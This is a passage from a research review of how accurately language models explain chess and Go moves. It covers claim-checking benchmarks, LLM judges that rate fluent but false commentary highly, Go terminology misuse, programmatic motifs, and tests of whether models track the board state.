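| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8 → 13.4 | 55.3 → 56.4 | 45.3 → 58.3 | 22.2 → 93.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 → 9.2 | 53.9 → 59.4 | 44.6 → 44.0 | 12.5 → 97.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7 → 14.6 | 40.5 → 54.8 | 30.1 → 53.2 | 23.9 → 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.1 | 24.7 | 16.0 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.5 | 22.0 | 13.9 | 27.6 |

Without tools, the best model got one checkable statement in ten wrong, and Qwen3-8B got more than half wrong. Tools lowered the share of wrong statements for all four models that could use them, and more than halved it for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek.

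Gemini's precision and recall fell with tools because it used up its allowed tool calls on 29.8% of positions without writing anything, and the researchers scored each blank as zero. In a later comparison that left out the blanks, 74.1% of Gemini's atomic claims were correct, about the same as without tools.

The two Qwen models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, so their scores describe only that setting. In a trial with reasoning on, Qwen3-8B used its whole output allowance before reaching an answer in 46 of 50 positions, and Qwen3-32B did so in 31. In one case, Qwen3-32B repeatedly counted the squares of a single row and never got to the move it was supposed to explain.

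GPT-5.4's sub-claim errors fell a lot, but its share of correct atomic claims rose by only about five points. The scoring rule may explain this, because one false sub-claim makes the whole atomic claim incorrect. If 9.2% of sub-claims are false and errors occur independently, an atomic claim with two sub-claims has an 82% chance of being entirely correct, while one with five has a 62% chance. If models write more detailed claims when they have tools, they may make fewer errors per detail and still get something wrong in many of their claims.

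The Qwen models mostly made basic errors, such as putting pieces on the wrong squares, naming the wrong attacker or continuing with an illegal move. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 largely avoided mistakes about the current board, but without tools their longer lines became inconsistent after several moves. With tools, most of the remaining errors were tactical. The models misjudged whether an idea worked, overlooked a defense or called a sequence forced when it was not.

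### Expert ideas and bad moves

A commentary can make true statements and still leave out why a move works. For the queen check on h4, the two reference claims are that the check drives White's king to g1 and that Black then wins White's queen by capturing on g2 with the rook. One commentary included both. Another praised the active queen, mentioned real threats against the king and correctly called the move strong. These statements were defensible, but the commentary never mentioned the rook capture, and its recall was zero.

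No model covered more than about 58% of the expert claims. The claims were possible to find, but different models left out different ones. Taking the best commentary for each position would raise coverage to 83.1%, and at least one commentary matched a reference claim in all but four of the 125 positions. Recall measures agreement with one expert's notes, though, so a commentary gets no credit for explaining another good line.

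Without tools, the models were very poor at recognizing bad moves. This test leaves out the 60 inaccuracies, on which people often disagree with the engine, so it covers 224 good moves and 41 mistakes or blunders. GPT-5.4 criticized 39 moves, of which only five were bad. Choosing 39 moves at random would have caught six on average. Criticizing every move would give an F1 score of 26.8, higher than GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro or DeepSeek V4 Pro achieved without tools. Qwen3-32B scored higher, catching 27 of the 41 bad moves, but it also criticized 64 good ones.

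With tools, GPT-5.4 caught all 41 and wrongly criticized only two good moves. But the labels came from Stockfish, as did the evaluations the model could request while writing. As the researchers acknowledge, the improvement mainly shows that models can use an engine's evaluations. It is weak evidence of how well they judge chess on their own.

### Newer measurements

Developers have since released stronger models than most of those in the table, so these error rates show how models performed in mid-2026. Bhaskar and colleagues tested some newer models in October 2026, including GPT-5.6-Sol, but they checked the moves in the explanations, not each statement in the prose.

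Their models end each explanation with a predicted line of play, so a program can follow the line without searching the text for it. The researchers counted a move as a mistake if it lowered the player's expected win rate by at least 10 percentage points compared with Stockfish's best move. This test accepts any sound continuation, unlike a comparison with the principal variation.

In 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5.6-Sol's first move was sound 81.9% of the time, and its whole line was sound 65.1% of the time. In 1,000 positions from ordinary games, the figures were 86.8% and 61.5%. Of the lines that began with a sound move, about a fifth of those in puzzles and almost three in ten of those in ordinary positions contained a later mistake. QUEEN, the chess-trained model, chose a sound first move in 97.1% of the ordinary positions, but its whole line was sound in only 66.6% of them. So even a model that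 plays well may misdescribe what happens next. However, the scores don't measure foresight alone, because each model decides how much of the line to give, and a longer line has more chances to fail.

Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, used a checker almost identical to ACT-Eval, except that it verifies each sub-claim separately. They measured how far training could improve an older model, Qwen3-8B, by testing its commentaries on 50 examples chosen by strong players. With positions given in FEN, 61.5% of the untrained model's sub-claims were false. Fine-tuning on 5,000 human annotations reduced this to 39.0%. When the model first practiced finding the best move, predicting the position after a move and choosing legal moves, also in FEN, the rate fell to 23.2%.

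About half of the atomic claims still contained an error. The format also mattered. When positions were drawn as text diagrams, fine-tuning on annotations reduced the error rate from 56.6% to 32.2%, or to 27.9% when the practice came first. But after practice with diagrams, the model produced more illegal sequences of moves than the untrained model had, because its commentaries gave longer continuations. Shorter continuations leave fewer chances for error, so error rates can penalize more informative commentary.

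### How far to trust the checker

ACT-Eval's tools return reliable facts about the board, but a language model chooses the tools, picks the position and interprets the results. Hebbar and colleagues therefore compared ACT-Eval's verdicts with those of four chess players rated between 1800 and 2200 on Lichess. The players judged 50 atomic claims without seeing ACT-Eval's verdicts. Hebbar and colleagues deliberately chose 35 claims that ACT-Eval had rejected and 15 that it had accepted.

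Each player agreed with ACT-Eval on between 69% and 83% of the claims, and pairs of players agreed with each other on between 73% and 91%. These percentages make the agreement look stronger than it was, because a player who called every claim incorrect would have agreed with ACT-Eval 70% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.285 among the four players, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Kappa tends to be low when most items belong in one category, as they did here.

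Individual players agreed with 83% to 94% of ACT-Eval's rejections, but with only 14% to 57% of its acceptances. Its rejection of a claim is therefore fairly reliable, but its acceptance is weak evidence that the claim is true.

Part of the reason is that the instructions tell the model to reject a claim only if a tool result directly contradicts it, and to read informal wording generously. If the model runs the wrong query, no contradiction appears and a false claim may pass. The comparison also makes the accepted claims look somewhat worse than they are, because the researchers counted the players' "mostly correct" answers as incorrect to match ACT-Eval's rule that one false part makes the whole claim incorrect. With only 15 accepted claims, a few different answers would change the percentages considerably.

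To find out how much the tools contribute, the researchers took the 29 claims that all four players had confidently marked as incorrect. ACT-Eval missed six of them (21%), while GPT-5.4 without tools missed 14 (48%). The researchers conclude that the tools account for most of ACT-Eval's ability to detect errors. That seems too strong, because the model caught 15 of the errors without tools and 23 with them.

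The 21% miss rate is probably also too low for ordinary commentary, because more than two thirds of the sampled claims were ones ACT-Eval had rejected. The six errors it missed were among the 15 claims it had accepted, and the 23 errors it caught were among the 35 it had rejected. If it accepts slightly more than half of all claims, as it did for GPT-5.4's commentaries, then at the same proportions it would miss around 40% of such errors. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but the true error rates in commentaries may well be higher than the reported ones.

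ACT-Eval also rejects some true claims. One example is the claim that White could not prevent a knight from reaching b4. GPT-5.4 tried several random replies by White and marked the claim as false, even though the knight move was still legal after them, which supported the claim. Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as a second checker, tested the pawn move that would stop the knight, found that it seriously worsened White's position, and accepted the claim. The checker may also reject a true claim if the model dropped the moves leading to the position earlier, when it split the text into atomic claims.

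The two checkers ranked the three models they both graded in the same order, from lowest error rate to highest: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the error rates depended on the checker. Gemini's commentaries had an error rate of 7.5% when GPT-5.4 checked them and 3.2% when Gemini did. GPT-5.4's commentaries had an error rate of 9.5% when GPT-5.4 checked them and 12.8% when Gemini did. Each checker gave its own model's commentaries a lower error rate than the other checker did, which could reflect a bias toward its own output or a tendency to miss the same errors it makes. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than any single percentage, especially when the gap is large.

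Recall held up better when two of the players checked 25 commentaries against the reference claims. Their scores correlated with ACT-Eval's at 0.73 and 0.75, and with each other at 0.84. ACT-Eval was stricter, giving an average recall of 0.33, while the players gave between 0.41 and 0.47. One player considered the reference claims complete for 92% of the positions, and the other for 88%. So models do seem to miss many expert ideas, although the table probably overstates how many.

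ACT-Eval labels some claims as unverifiable and leaves them out of its factual scores. For example, "Black's rook is active on a2" is a fair description, but no tool has a threshold for activity. Excluding such claims avoids false precision, but it also means that a commentary can be wrong about the strategy and still have a low error rate. A writer could even get a perfect score for precision by stating only that the rook moves from e1 to e8. Recall would show the omission in the 125 positions with reference claims, but no measure in the benchmark would show it in the other 200.

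## Plausibility: why fluent wording and expert terms are weak evidence

Someone who reads an explanation without a rules library has to judge it by the writing, such as how well the sentences flow, how much detail they give and whether the terms sound right. Each of these features is evidence of truth only if true explanations have it more often than false ones:

odds(true, given the feature) = odds(true) × P(feature | true) / P(feature | false).

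If 95% of a model's true explanations are fluent and 95% of its false ones are too, the ratio of the two rates is 1, and a reader can't use fluency to judge whether an explanation is true.

### Fluency and detail

Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, asked five chess players rated above 1500 on Chess.com to score comments on 50 moves. The players read five comments per move, in random order. One came from a user of a chess website and one from a small network that other researchers had trained on such comments in 2018. GPT-4o wrote the other three: one without help, one with an engine's evaluation, and one with the evaluation and a list of relevant chess concepts, such as king safety. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

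| Source of the comments | Words per comment | Correctness | Completeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website users | 15.6 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Small network from 2018 | 8.9 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 27.1 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o with engine evaluation | 26.2 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o with engine evaluation and concepts | 28.5 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.91 |

GPT-4o without help wrote much more fluently than the website users but was correct much less often. The most fluent comments, in the last row, were about as correct as the human ones, so fluency isn't evidence of error either. Across the three GPT-4o rows, correctness varies from 0.36 to 0.60, while fluency and length hardly change.

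Detail makes an explanation more informative, but it also adds claims that can be false. The 2018 network avoided many errors because its comments contained very little specific information. One of them was "Black moves his queen to a safe square", which is hard to get wrong and explains almost nothing. Kim and colleagues found that the engine's evaluation led GPT-4o to write more detailed explanations, some of which got small facts wrong. A detailed explanation is therefore more useful to someone who can check it, but the detail is not a reason to believe it.

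These are averages for five sources, so they don't show whether the more fluent of two comments by the same source is more likely to be true. The players agreed moderately about which comments were correct (Fleiss' kappa of 0.54), but much less about which were fluent (0.23) or clear (0.18).

### A language model as the judge

Asking players to score every comment is slow, so Kim and colleagues also built an automatic judge, GCC-Eval. It asks a GPT model to rate a comment from 1 to 5 in four separate prompts:

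- Relevance: the comment includes only information that bears on the move.
- Completeness: it covers all the critical points on the board.
- Clarity: it is detailed and free of vague statements.
- Fluency: it is well structured and coherent.

For relevance and completeness, the prompt includes the position, the move and an engine's analysis, with its evaluation of the move, the expected reply and the best alternatives. Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues say the judge also receives a human reference comment, but the prompts that Kim and colleagues print don't contain one.

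The final score uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the five possible ratings:

score = Σ s × p(s), for s from 1 to 5.

If the model gives a probability of 0.1 to a rating of 3, 0.6 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5, the score is 4.2.

None of the four prompts includes a question about whether the comment is true. The false explanation from the start of the report, that Re8 forks the king and the rook on a2, meets the relevance criterion as written because it is about the move, praises it and names a specific reason for playing it. The engine analysis would confirm that Re8 is the best move, but would not show which squares a rook on e8 attacks. A judge could still lower the score if it noticed the error, but it would have to work out those squares itself.

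Kim and colleagues validated GCC-Eval by comparing its scores with the players' scores. The correlations ranged from 0.40 for relevance to 0.56 for completeness. Older metrics, which count the words a comment shares with a reference comment, did much worse and mostly had negative correlations. But GCC-Eval has no score for correctness, so this validation could not show whether it fails to detect false statements.

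The averages also suggest that the judge favors the style of language models. For relevance, the players and GCC-Eval gave the website users' comments nearly the same score (0.52 and 0.51), but GCC-Eval scored GPT-4o's unaided comments much higher than the players did (0.79 versus 0.49). People and models may use a rating scale differently, but that alone would not explain why the gap is large only for GPT-4o's comments.

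Hebbar and colleagues tested the judge, GCC-Eval, on 1,948 chess commentaries. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote theirs with and without chess tools, while Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B had no tools. In 451 of the commentaries, the researchers' claim-by-claim checker, ACT-Eval, found that at least half of the checkable statements were false. GCC-Eval still gave 33.5% of these 451 at least 4 out of 5 for relevance, and 14.0% at least 4 for completeness. It gave 4.9 to one commentary in which two of the three main claims were false.

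The figure of 33.5% depends heavily on which models wrote the wrong texts, because GCC-Eval treats the models very differently:

| Model, without tools | Mostly wrong texts with high relevance | All texts with high relevance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 7.4% |

The overall figure would have been about 97% if GPT-5.4 had written all the wrong texts, and 8% if Qwen3-8B had written them. A mixture of 29% from GPT-5.4 and 71% from Qwen3-8B would give 33.5%, although the judge's ability to spot errors would be the same in all three cases.

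The comparison within each model is therefore more informative. The last column covers all the texts, including the wrong ones, so it understates any difference between the wrong texts and the rest. For GPT-5.4, the wrong texts have the same rate as all the texts, so the remaining texts must have it too. The fraction in the formula is then 1, and a high relevance score is no evidence of whether a GPT-5.4 commentary is mostly wrong. For Qwen3-8B, the remaining texts must have a rate below 7.4%, so GCC-Eval gave the wrong texts high scores slightly more often.

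Two features of the test may hide some of the judge's ability to detect errors. Almost all of GPT-5.4's texts passed the cutoff of 4, so the judge could have given the wrong ones 4.2 and the others 4.8 without affecting the result. ACT-Eval also misses some errors, so some of the other texts are worse than they appear. A judge that detected errors well should still have shown a clear gap, at least for Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-8B.

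Plausibility is some evidence of accuracy when comparing commentaries from different models. GPT-5.4 scores far higher on plausibility than Qwen3-8B and makes far fewer false statements, so a reader who doesn't know which model wrote which commentary has some reason to trust the more plausible one. A reader who already knows which model wrote a commentary learns little more from its plausibility.

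Kim and colleagues suggest using GCC-Eval as a training objective in place of human evaluators. Given these results, that seems risky, because a false but relevant-sounding statement can raise the score as much as a true one, and training would reward both.

### Tone and readers' trust

Human readers also respond to style. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) studied people who searched for information with a chatbot and could use fact-checking tools. A warm tone made them more likely to agree with incorrect answers. Some users always checked the answers and others never did, depending on their characteristics. Those who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate.

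Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found a similar effect of conversational style, as McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. People tend to assume that machines lack human intuition and judgment, but this assumption weakened as the chatbot became more conversational, even when its information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong". Verification tools helped make users more skeptical.

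Both studies concern tone rather than grammar or expert vocabulary, and neither involves chess. But tone is an especially poor guide to truth, because a developer can make a chatbot warmer with a single instruction that leaves its knowledge unchanged. Readers of chess explanations can usually check them against the board in front of them, but Yazan and colleagues' results suggest that some never would.

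### Expert terms in Go

Someone who uses technical terms has probably studied the subject, so vocabulary might seem better evidence than tone. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model called LoGos to play Go and analyze its moves in words. On a test of choosing good moves, the larger version of LoGos scored 88.6%, slightly above a program that imitates top amateurs and professionals (87.8%).

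Strong amateur players reviewed 226 of LoGos's answers. They judged 218 of the moves correct, but only 121 of those had a correct explanation; 60 had an ambiguous one and 37 had a wrong one. Go has more than 600 terms, each for a specific local pattern of stones, and in some of the errors, LoGos used a term where the pattern was absent.

The ambiguous explanations often contained phrases such as "establishing strong positional influence". Ma and colleagues note that such a description is broadly valid in the opening but gives little information. Because it fits almost any opening move, including bad ones, it doesn't help a reader tell good moves from bad ones, and a reviewer can hardly prove it wrong.

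Terms with exact definitions allow a stricter test. In Go, players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. Stones of one color connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A group with no liberties comes off the board. Atari is a move that leaves an enemy group with one liberty and threatens to capture it on the next turn. In this part of a board, X is Black, O is White, and the points marked `a` and `b` are empty.

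```
. . . . . .
. . X X . .
. X O O b .
. . X a . .
. . . . . .
```

The two white stones have two liberties, `a` and `b`. If Black plays at `a`, only `b` remains, so the move is atari. If the black stone directly above the right-hand white stone were one point higher, the position would look almost the same, but the white group would have a third liberty and Black's move at `a` would no longer be atari.

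A move is sente if the opponent would lose too much by ignoring it. Atari is often sente, but not always. White may let Black capture the two stones if White has a large gain available elsewhere. A player can identify atari just by counting the group's liberties, but has to consider the whole board to judge whether the move is sente.

In *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026) used such edits to test the smaller version of LoGos. They first fine-tuned it on 9,398 examples to name the term for a move, estimate the player's chance of winning and write a comment. They then built 1,000 pairs of positions that differed in the location of one stone. The tested move was atari in the original position but not in the edited one, so a model that applies the term correctly should use it only for the original.

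| Positions in which the model called the move atari | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the original (correct) | 14.6% |
| Both | 58.1% |
| Neither | 25.8% |
| Only the edited one | 1.5% |

The model would have looked much better on an ordinary vocabulary test. In the original positions, it identified 72.7% of the atari moves and correctly withheld the term from 92.4% of the comparison moves, which were good moves that did not create atari. These average about 83%. But in the edited positions, it still called the first move atari 59.6% of the time. A program that guessed separately for each position, using the term as often as the model did, would have got about 29% of the pairs right, twice the model's share. The model seems to have relied on features that the edit left unchanged, such as a crowded group of enemy stones, and rarely on the exact number of liberties.

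The model recognized atari less often against larger groups, in 69.8% of cases for groups of two stones and 58.0% for groups of five or more. This fits the idea that it has trouble tracking which stones are connected and where their liberties are, although positions with larger groups may also differ in other ways.

Chen and colleagues tested sente by comparing the model's estimates of the chance of winning with those of the engine KataGo, rather than by asking the model to use the word. In 500 further positions, the move was atari but not sente, because the opponent gained more by playing elsewhere than by saving the stones. KataGo gave the player an average winning chance of 3.8% after the atari and 47.9% after a better move. In these positions, an explanation such as "This is atari, so White has to answer" would be right about the atari but wrong about the need to answer.

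The model's own estimates were mostly close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers counted a preference only when it put one move above 50% and the other below. These clear cases made up 9% of the 500 positions, and the model preferred the better move in 46.7% of them. It preferred the move more often when it described that move as atari (73.1% of clear cases) than when it did not (26.3%). The same was true in the edited positions, where the move was not atari (90.8% against 50.0%).

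These percentages are based on only about 45 clear cases in the 500 positions. The study also doesn't show that the word caused the preference. In the training examples the term comes before the winning chance, so it could influence the estimate, but a misreading of the board could also produce both the term and the estimate. Chen and colleagues tested only one model, which they had fine-tuned themselves, and other models may use the terms better. Their result does show that a model can use a term correctly in most ordinary cases without checking the condition that defines it.

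### Motifs written as programs

A short program can check for atari by counting liberties. Press and Golubev (2026) apply the same idea to a wide range of motifs, or recurring features of positions, in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*. They have language models write each motif as a Python function that takes a position and returns True or False, so anyone can run it to check whether the motif is present.

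Writing a program also requires deciding what a term means. Most of the models in the study produced a motif for material advantage, but their thresholds differed. Claude Opus 5 required a lead of at least one pawn and GLM-5.2 required two. GPT-5.5 required one pawn, but added a bonus of 0.4 pawns for having two bishops. In prose, all three could write that White has a material advantage, and a reader would not see that their definitions differed.

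A motif can be present on the board and still be a poor explanation. To test for this, Press and Golubev took 100 positions from master games and used Stockfish to generate likely continuations of the best move and of a weaker one. The player kept the advantage in the first group of resulting positions, which followed the best move, but not in the second. A third group, the nearby negatives, began like the first, but the player then made a weaker move and lost the advantage. These positions look much like those in the first group.

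The researchers showed a model four positions from each of the first two groups and asked for motifs that explained the difference. They then ran each motif on eight unseen positions from each of the three groups. It should return True for the good positions and False for the others. Its score is the lowest of its three accuracies:

score = min(accuracy on good positions, accuracy on bad positions, accuracy on nearby negatives).

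One motif from Claude Fable 5 checked whether White's queen was on d1 and Black's was on a5. It fitted the examples but also held in every nearby negative, so it scored 0. Statements like this are true and specific, but they don't identify what makes the move good. When Press and Golubev simply asked for motifs, Fable 5's scored 0.031 on average and GPT-5.6-Sol's scored 0.062.

Their own method, BinProp, first builds a collection of general motifs. In each of 100 rounds, a language model proposes a motif, and a program checks for it in 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. BinProp keeps the motif if its frequency is more than one percentage point higher in the winning positions and it doesn't largely duplicate a stronger motif. Being ahead in material, for instance, holds in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. To explain a move, BinProp picks motifs that are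 both useful in general and a good fit for the move's continuations.

This method raised Fable 5's average to 0.296 and GPT-5.6-Sol's to 0.205. In Go, it raised Fable 5's average from 0.159 to 0.314. One of the Go motifs extends the idea behind atari to the whole board by counting each player's stones in groups close to capture, meaning those with at most two liberties left.

Even the improved chess scores are low. A program that answered True or False at random would get roughly half of each group right but average about 0.35, because only the lowest accuracy counts. Real motifs can do worse because the nearby negatives resemble the good positions, so a motif that holds in one group tends to hold in the other. BinProp's motifs are clearly better than those from direct prompting, but most of them still don't reliably distinguish keeping an advantage from losing it.

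Press and Golubev also scored ordinary prose, commentary that Fable 5 wrote using Kim and colleagues' concept-guided method. They translated each text into up to three functions and used two further checks to confirm that the translation preserved the meaning. The commentary averaged 0.051. When Kim and colleagues used the method with GPT-4o, the commentary received GCC-Eval's highest relevance score, 0.89 out of 1. The numbers are not directly comparable because the texts and models differ, but a commentary method can evidently do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

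Expert readers' preferences were only loosely related to the scores. Fifteen titled chess players picked the explanation they preferred from each pair without knowing the scores. They preferred the higher-scoring one in 60.8% of 232 choices (95% confidence interval 49.8% to 71.5%, which just includes an even split). Two players who judged the same pair agreed 63% of the time. On the pairs where all the players agreed, they preferred the higher-scoring explanation in 77.5% of choices. An expert's impression is therefore some evidence that an explanation rests on a general idea, mainly when other experts agree.

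Press and Golubev point out that the score measures how well a motif separates good positions from bad ones, not whether the engine used that idea. A high score is therefore no evidence of process faithfulness. Motifs can also be hard to interpret, even when they are written as programs. Of Fable 5's 20 motifs, 19 combined several ideas. One of those 19 could hold because of a profitable capture, a weak pawn, an advanced pawn or an attack on the king, so a reader who knows the motif is present still doesn't know which reason applies.

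### Initiative and other terms without an agreed test

Some common terms, such as "initiative", have no accepted definition that a program could apply. Roughly, a player has the initiative when the opponent has to keep responding to threats. ACT-Eval's instructions list initiative, pressure and coordination as subjective or unverifiable. One comment that Kim and colleagues print as a good example ends by crediting a queen move with "maintaining the initiative". It names one threat, a passed pawn that Black is preparing to advance, but doesn't say how White must respond.

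A simple program could measure initiative by counting attacks on enemy pieces. In the endgame from the start of the report, if White plays Re7, White's rook attacks the pawn on f7 and Black's rook attacks the pawn on f2, so each side's count is one. But Black can check on a1 and force checkmate, so any player would say Black has the initiative.

The Go study suggests a better approach, which is to use an engine to calculate how much the opponent would lose by ignoring each move. A player would have the initiative after a series of moves that the opponent could ignore only at a large loss. This would classify the endgame correctly, but someone would still have to decide how large the loss must be and how many such moves make a series. Claude Opus 5 made a similar choice in one of its motifs, for positions where the opponent's moves are unusually risky. The motif applies when the share of legal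 moves that could lose the moving piece is at least 12 percentage points higher for the opponent than for the player. A threshold of 10 or 15 points would be just as defensible, and would change the category of some positions.

A model given the right concepts may still apply them incorrectly. In Kim and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's rate of references to illegal moves or missing pieces fell from 0.46 to 0.20 when it received an engine's evaluation and the relevant concepts, but its rate of errors about positional or long-term advantage stayed at 0.28.

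A writer can make a claim about initiative easier to test by adding the moves behind it. "Black has the initiative" is too vague to check by itself, but a rules library can play out the line in "Black has the initiative because Ra1+ forces the rook back to e1, where Black captures it with checkmate." The moves also show the reader what the writer meant by "initiative."

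## Knowledge of the position: what a model can answer and what its activations encode

A rules library can show that a claim about the board is false, but not why the model wrote it. Suppose a model discusses Re7 in the endgame from the start of the report and writes, "If Black's rook goes to a1, White's rook captures it." White's only rook has just moved from e1 to e7, so it can't capture anything on a1. The mistake could have any of three causes.

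| Cause | What happened in the example | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the position | The model registered a second white rook on d1 | Ask about the position as given, or add a list of the pieces to the prompt and see whether the error disappears |
| Losing track | The model registered the rook on e1 but did not update its square after Re7 | Ask where the rook is after the moves, then show the new position and ask again |
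| Misreporting | The model encoded the rook on e7 and still wrote about a capture on a1 | Read the rook's square from the model's activations as it writes the claim |

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally for each token. A model can also misread relations between pieces, for example by taking a defended pawn to be undefended. Misreporting doesn't imply deceit, since the model may just be repeating a common chess phrase that is false in that position.

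Questions alone can separate the first two causes. A model that answers correctly about the given position but wrongly about the position after Re7 has lost track of the position. If it answers both correctly, it may have misreported, or it may have lost track only while writing the explanation and started over when asked separately. Researchers need evidence from inside the network to tell these two cases apart.

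### Questions with and without a board

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests models in small worlds, including chess, where a program always tracks the true state. For chess, the researchers take positions from Lichess puzzles and play 14 random legal moves, so that a model can't rely on having seen the puzzle. They then ask seven kinds of question, about 50 of each.

In three kinds of question, the model sees a text diagram and says whether one piece can capture another, whether an attacked piece has a defender, or whether a piece is both attacked and undefended. In two more, it sees the diagram and says whether a player would be in check, or how many pieces would have lost all their defenders, after one or two stated moves. In the last two, it sees only a list of moves. For one, it counts the pieces that a side lost over 25 to 88 moves. For the other, it gives a legal move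 after a sequence of more than 40 moves.

The table gives error rates in percent for some of the models.

| Model | Board shown | One or two moves ahead | Captures, no board | Legal move, no board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning | 7.3 | 13.0 | 75.0 | 36.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 10.7 | 44.0 | 8.3 | 10.0 |
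| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 22.7 | 48.0 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 47.3 | 43.0 | 85.4 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4o | 51.3 | 53.0 | 91.7 | 90.0 |

Newer versions of these models have since been released, so the pattern matters more than the rates. As the three causes would suggest, GPT-5.4-mini reads a visible board fairly well but does much worse when it has to follow a long game. GPT-4o does about as well as chance on the static questions, which are all yes or no, so it misreads even a visible board. GPT-5.5 got almost half its answers wrong without reasoning and nearly all of them right with it. The comparison favors reasoning, though, because Liu and colleagues by default allowed 256 tokens for an answer and a further 16,000 for thinking.

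The two Claude models make far fewer errors when they are given no board, the opposite of what one would expect. This is less surprising given that the questions without a board don't always require tracking one. In the researchers' sample question for the capture count, every move appears in SAN as well as UCI, so a model can count the capture signs (x) among one side's moves without knowing where any piece stands. The sample for the legal-move question ends with White's king moving to d2 and Black's rook to e4. A model that used only the king's last move and picked one of the eight squares next to d2 at random would have a five in eight chance of being right.

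The Claude models' high error rates for one or two moves ahead are also hard to interpret, because that column averages two kinds of question in equal numbers. A model that always recognized check and always miscounted the undefended pieces would score 50%, close to both models' results. The average alone doesn't show whether the Claude models fail to update the board or just count badly.

A further condition adds a FEN line in which two pieces have swapped places, while the diagram stays correct. GPT-5.5's overall error rate with reasoning rises from 0.3% to 4.0%, and its error rate on questions about one or two moves ahead rises from 1.0% to 9.0%. A contradictory line of text therefore sometimes misleads even a model that reads the diagram almost perfectly. Several weaker models, however, improve sharply on the legal-move question. GLM-5's error rate falls from 94% to 38% and GPT-4o's from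 90% to 46%, probably because a nearly correct position is more useful to them than a long list of moves. That would suggest that their main difficulty is losing track of the position. Their error rates for the capture count, which a FEN line doesn't contain, hardly change.

GPT-5.4 made no errors on the static questions, but the claim-by-claim checker ACT-Eval found that 22.0% of the checkable statements in its unaided commentary were false. The studies used different positions and prompts, and explaining a position involves harder questions than whether a pawn has a defender. Still, GPT-5.4's accuracy on the static questions makes it unlikely that most of the false statements came from misreading the board. Losing track of the position as moves are played fits the commentary better, since Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues saw GPT-5.4's longer lines become inconsistent after several moves.

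### From rules to explanations

*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) covers a wider range of knowledge, with 3,500 questions in five categories, arranged roughly in the order a player learns them.

| Category | Questions | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | 1,100 | List pieces, legal moves or attacked squares, or update the position after up to 15 moves |
| Motifs | 600 | Find pins, forks, skewers, batteries and special kinds of check |
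| Short tactics | 900 | Give the first move of a puzzle's solution |
| Position judgment | 500 | Choose the engine's evaluation from five values |
| Semantic | 400 | Choose the one true and informative comment on a move from four |

GPT-5 with reasoning scored highest overall, at 79.3%. It got 97% on the structural questions but only 40% on position judgment, where guessing would give 20%, so a model can know the board well and still judge the position poorly. Short tactics were hardest across all the models, averaging 17.4%. The semantic questions are the closest to explanation. In these, Wen and colleagues vary how easily the false comments could be mistaken for the true one. Some come from unrelated positions, and others share chess terms, piece types or a similar meaning with the true comment.

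Some of the structural questions directly test whether a model loses track of the position. The model gets a starting position and 1 to 5, 6 to 10 or 11 to 15 moves, and must write the resulting FEN. Because the prompt includes the starting position, this is a cleaner test than a list of moves alone. The answer must match the correct FEN exactly, including castling rights and move counters, so a model can place every piece correctly and still fail. For questions about a piece's moves, the benchmark treats any pinned piece as unable to move. A pinned rook can often move along the line of the pin and even capture the pinning piece, so a model that applied the rules correctly could lose a point.

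The researchers read GPT-5's wrong answers and found four recurring problems. The model misread the board or invented pieces, misjudged which moves were legal, analyzed a position soundly but then gave a different move, or wrongly concluded that no answer existed. The third problem resembles misreporting, but it concerns the choice of move rather than a statement about the board.

To measure how much misreading matters, Wen and colleagues added a list of all the pieces and their squares to the prompt. A model that fails only because it can't decode FEN should then succeed. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy rose from 14.5% to 23.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 24.1% to 31.0%. The researchers take this as evidence that misreading is a severe problem. It was clearly one problem for these two models, but both still got more than two thirds of the questions wrong even with the list. The gain may also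 be slightly inflated, because one of the 50 tasks asks for this same list. If the prompts for that task also included the list, they contained the answers to about 3% of the benchmark.

### The same position in another form

A model might also answer well about familiar-looking boards and fail on equivalent ones. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six models to evaluate about 3,000 positions in centipawns and compared the scores for equivalent versions. They made the versions in four ways:

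- Rotation turns the whole board. The researchers use positions without pawns, because pawns move in only one direction.
- Mirroring exchanges the left and right sides, so the a-file becomes the h-file.
- Recoloring exchanges White and Black, so a score stated from White's side should change sign.
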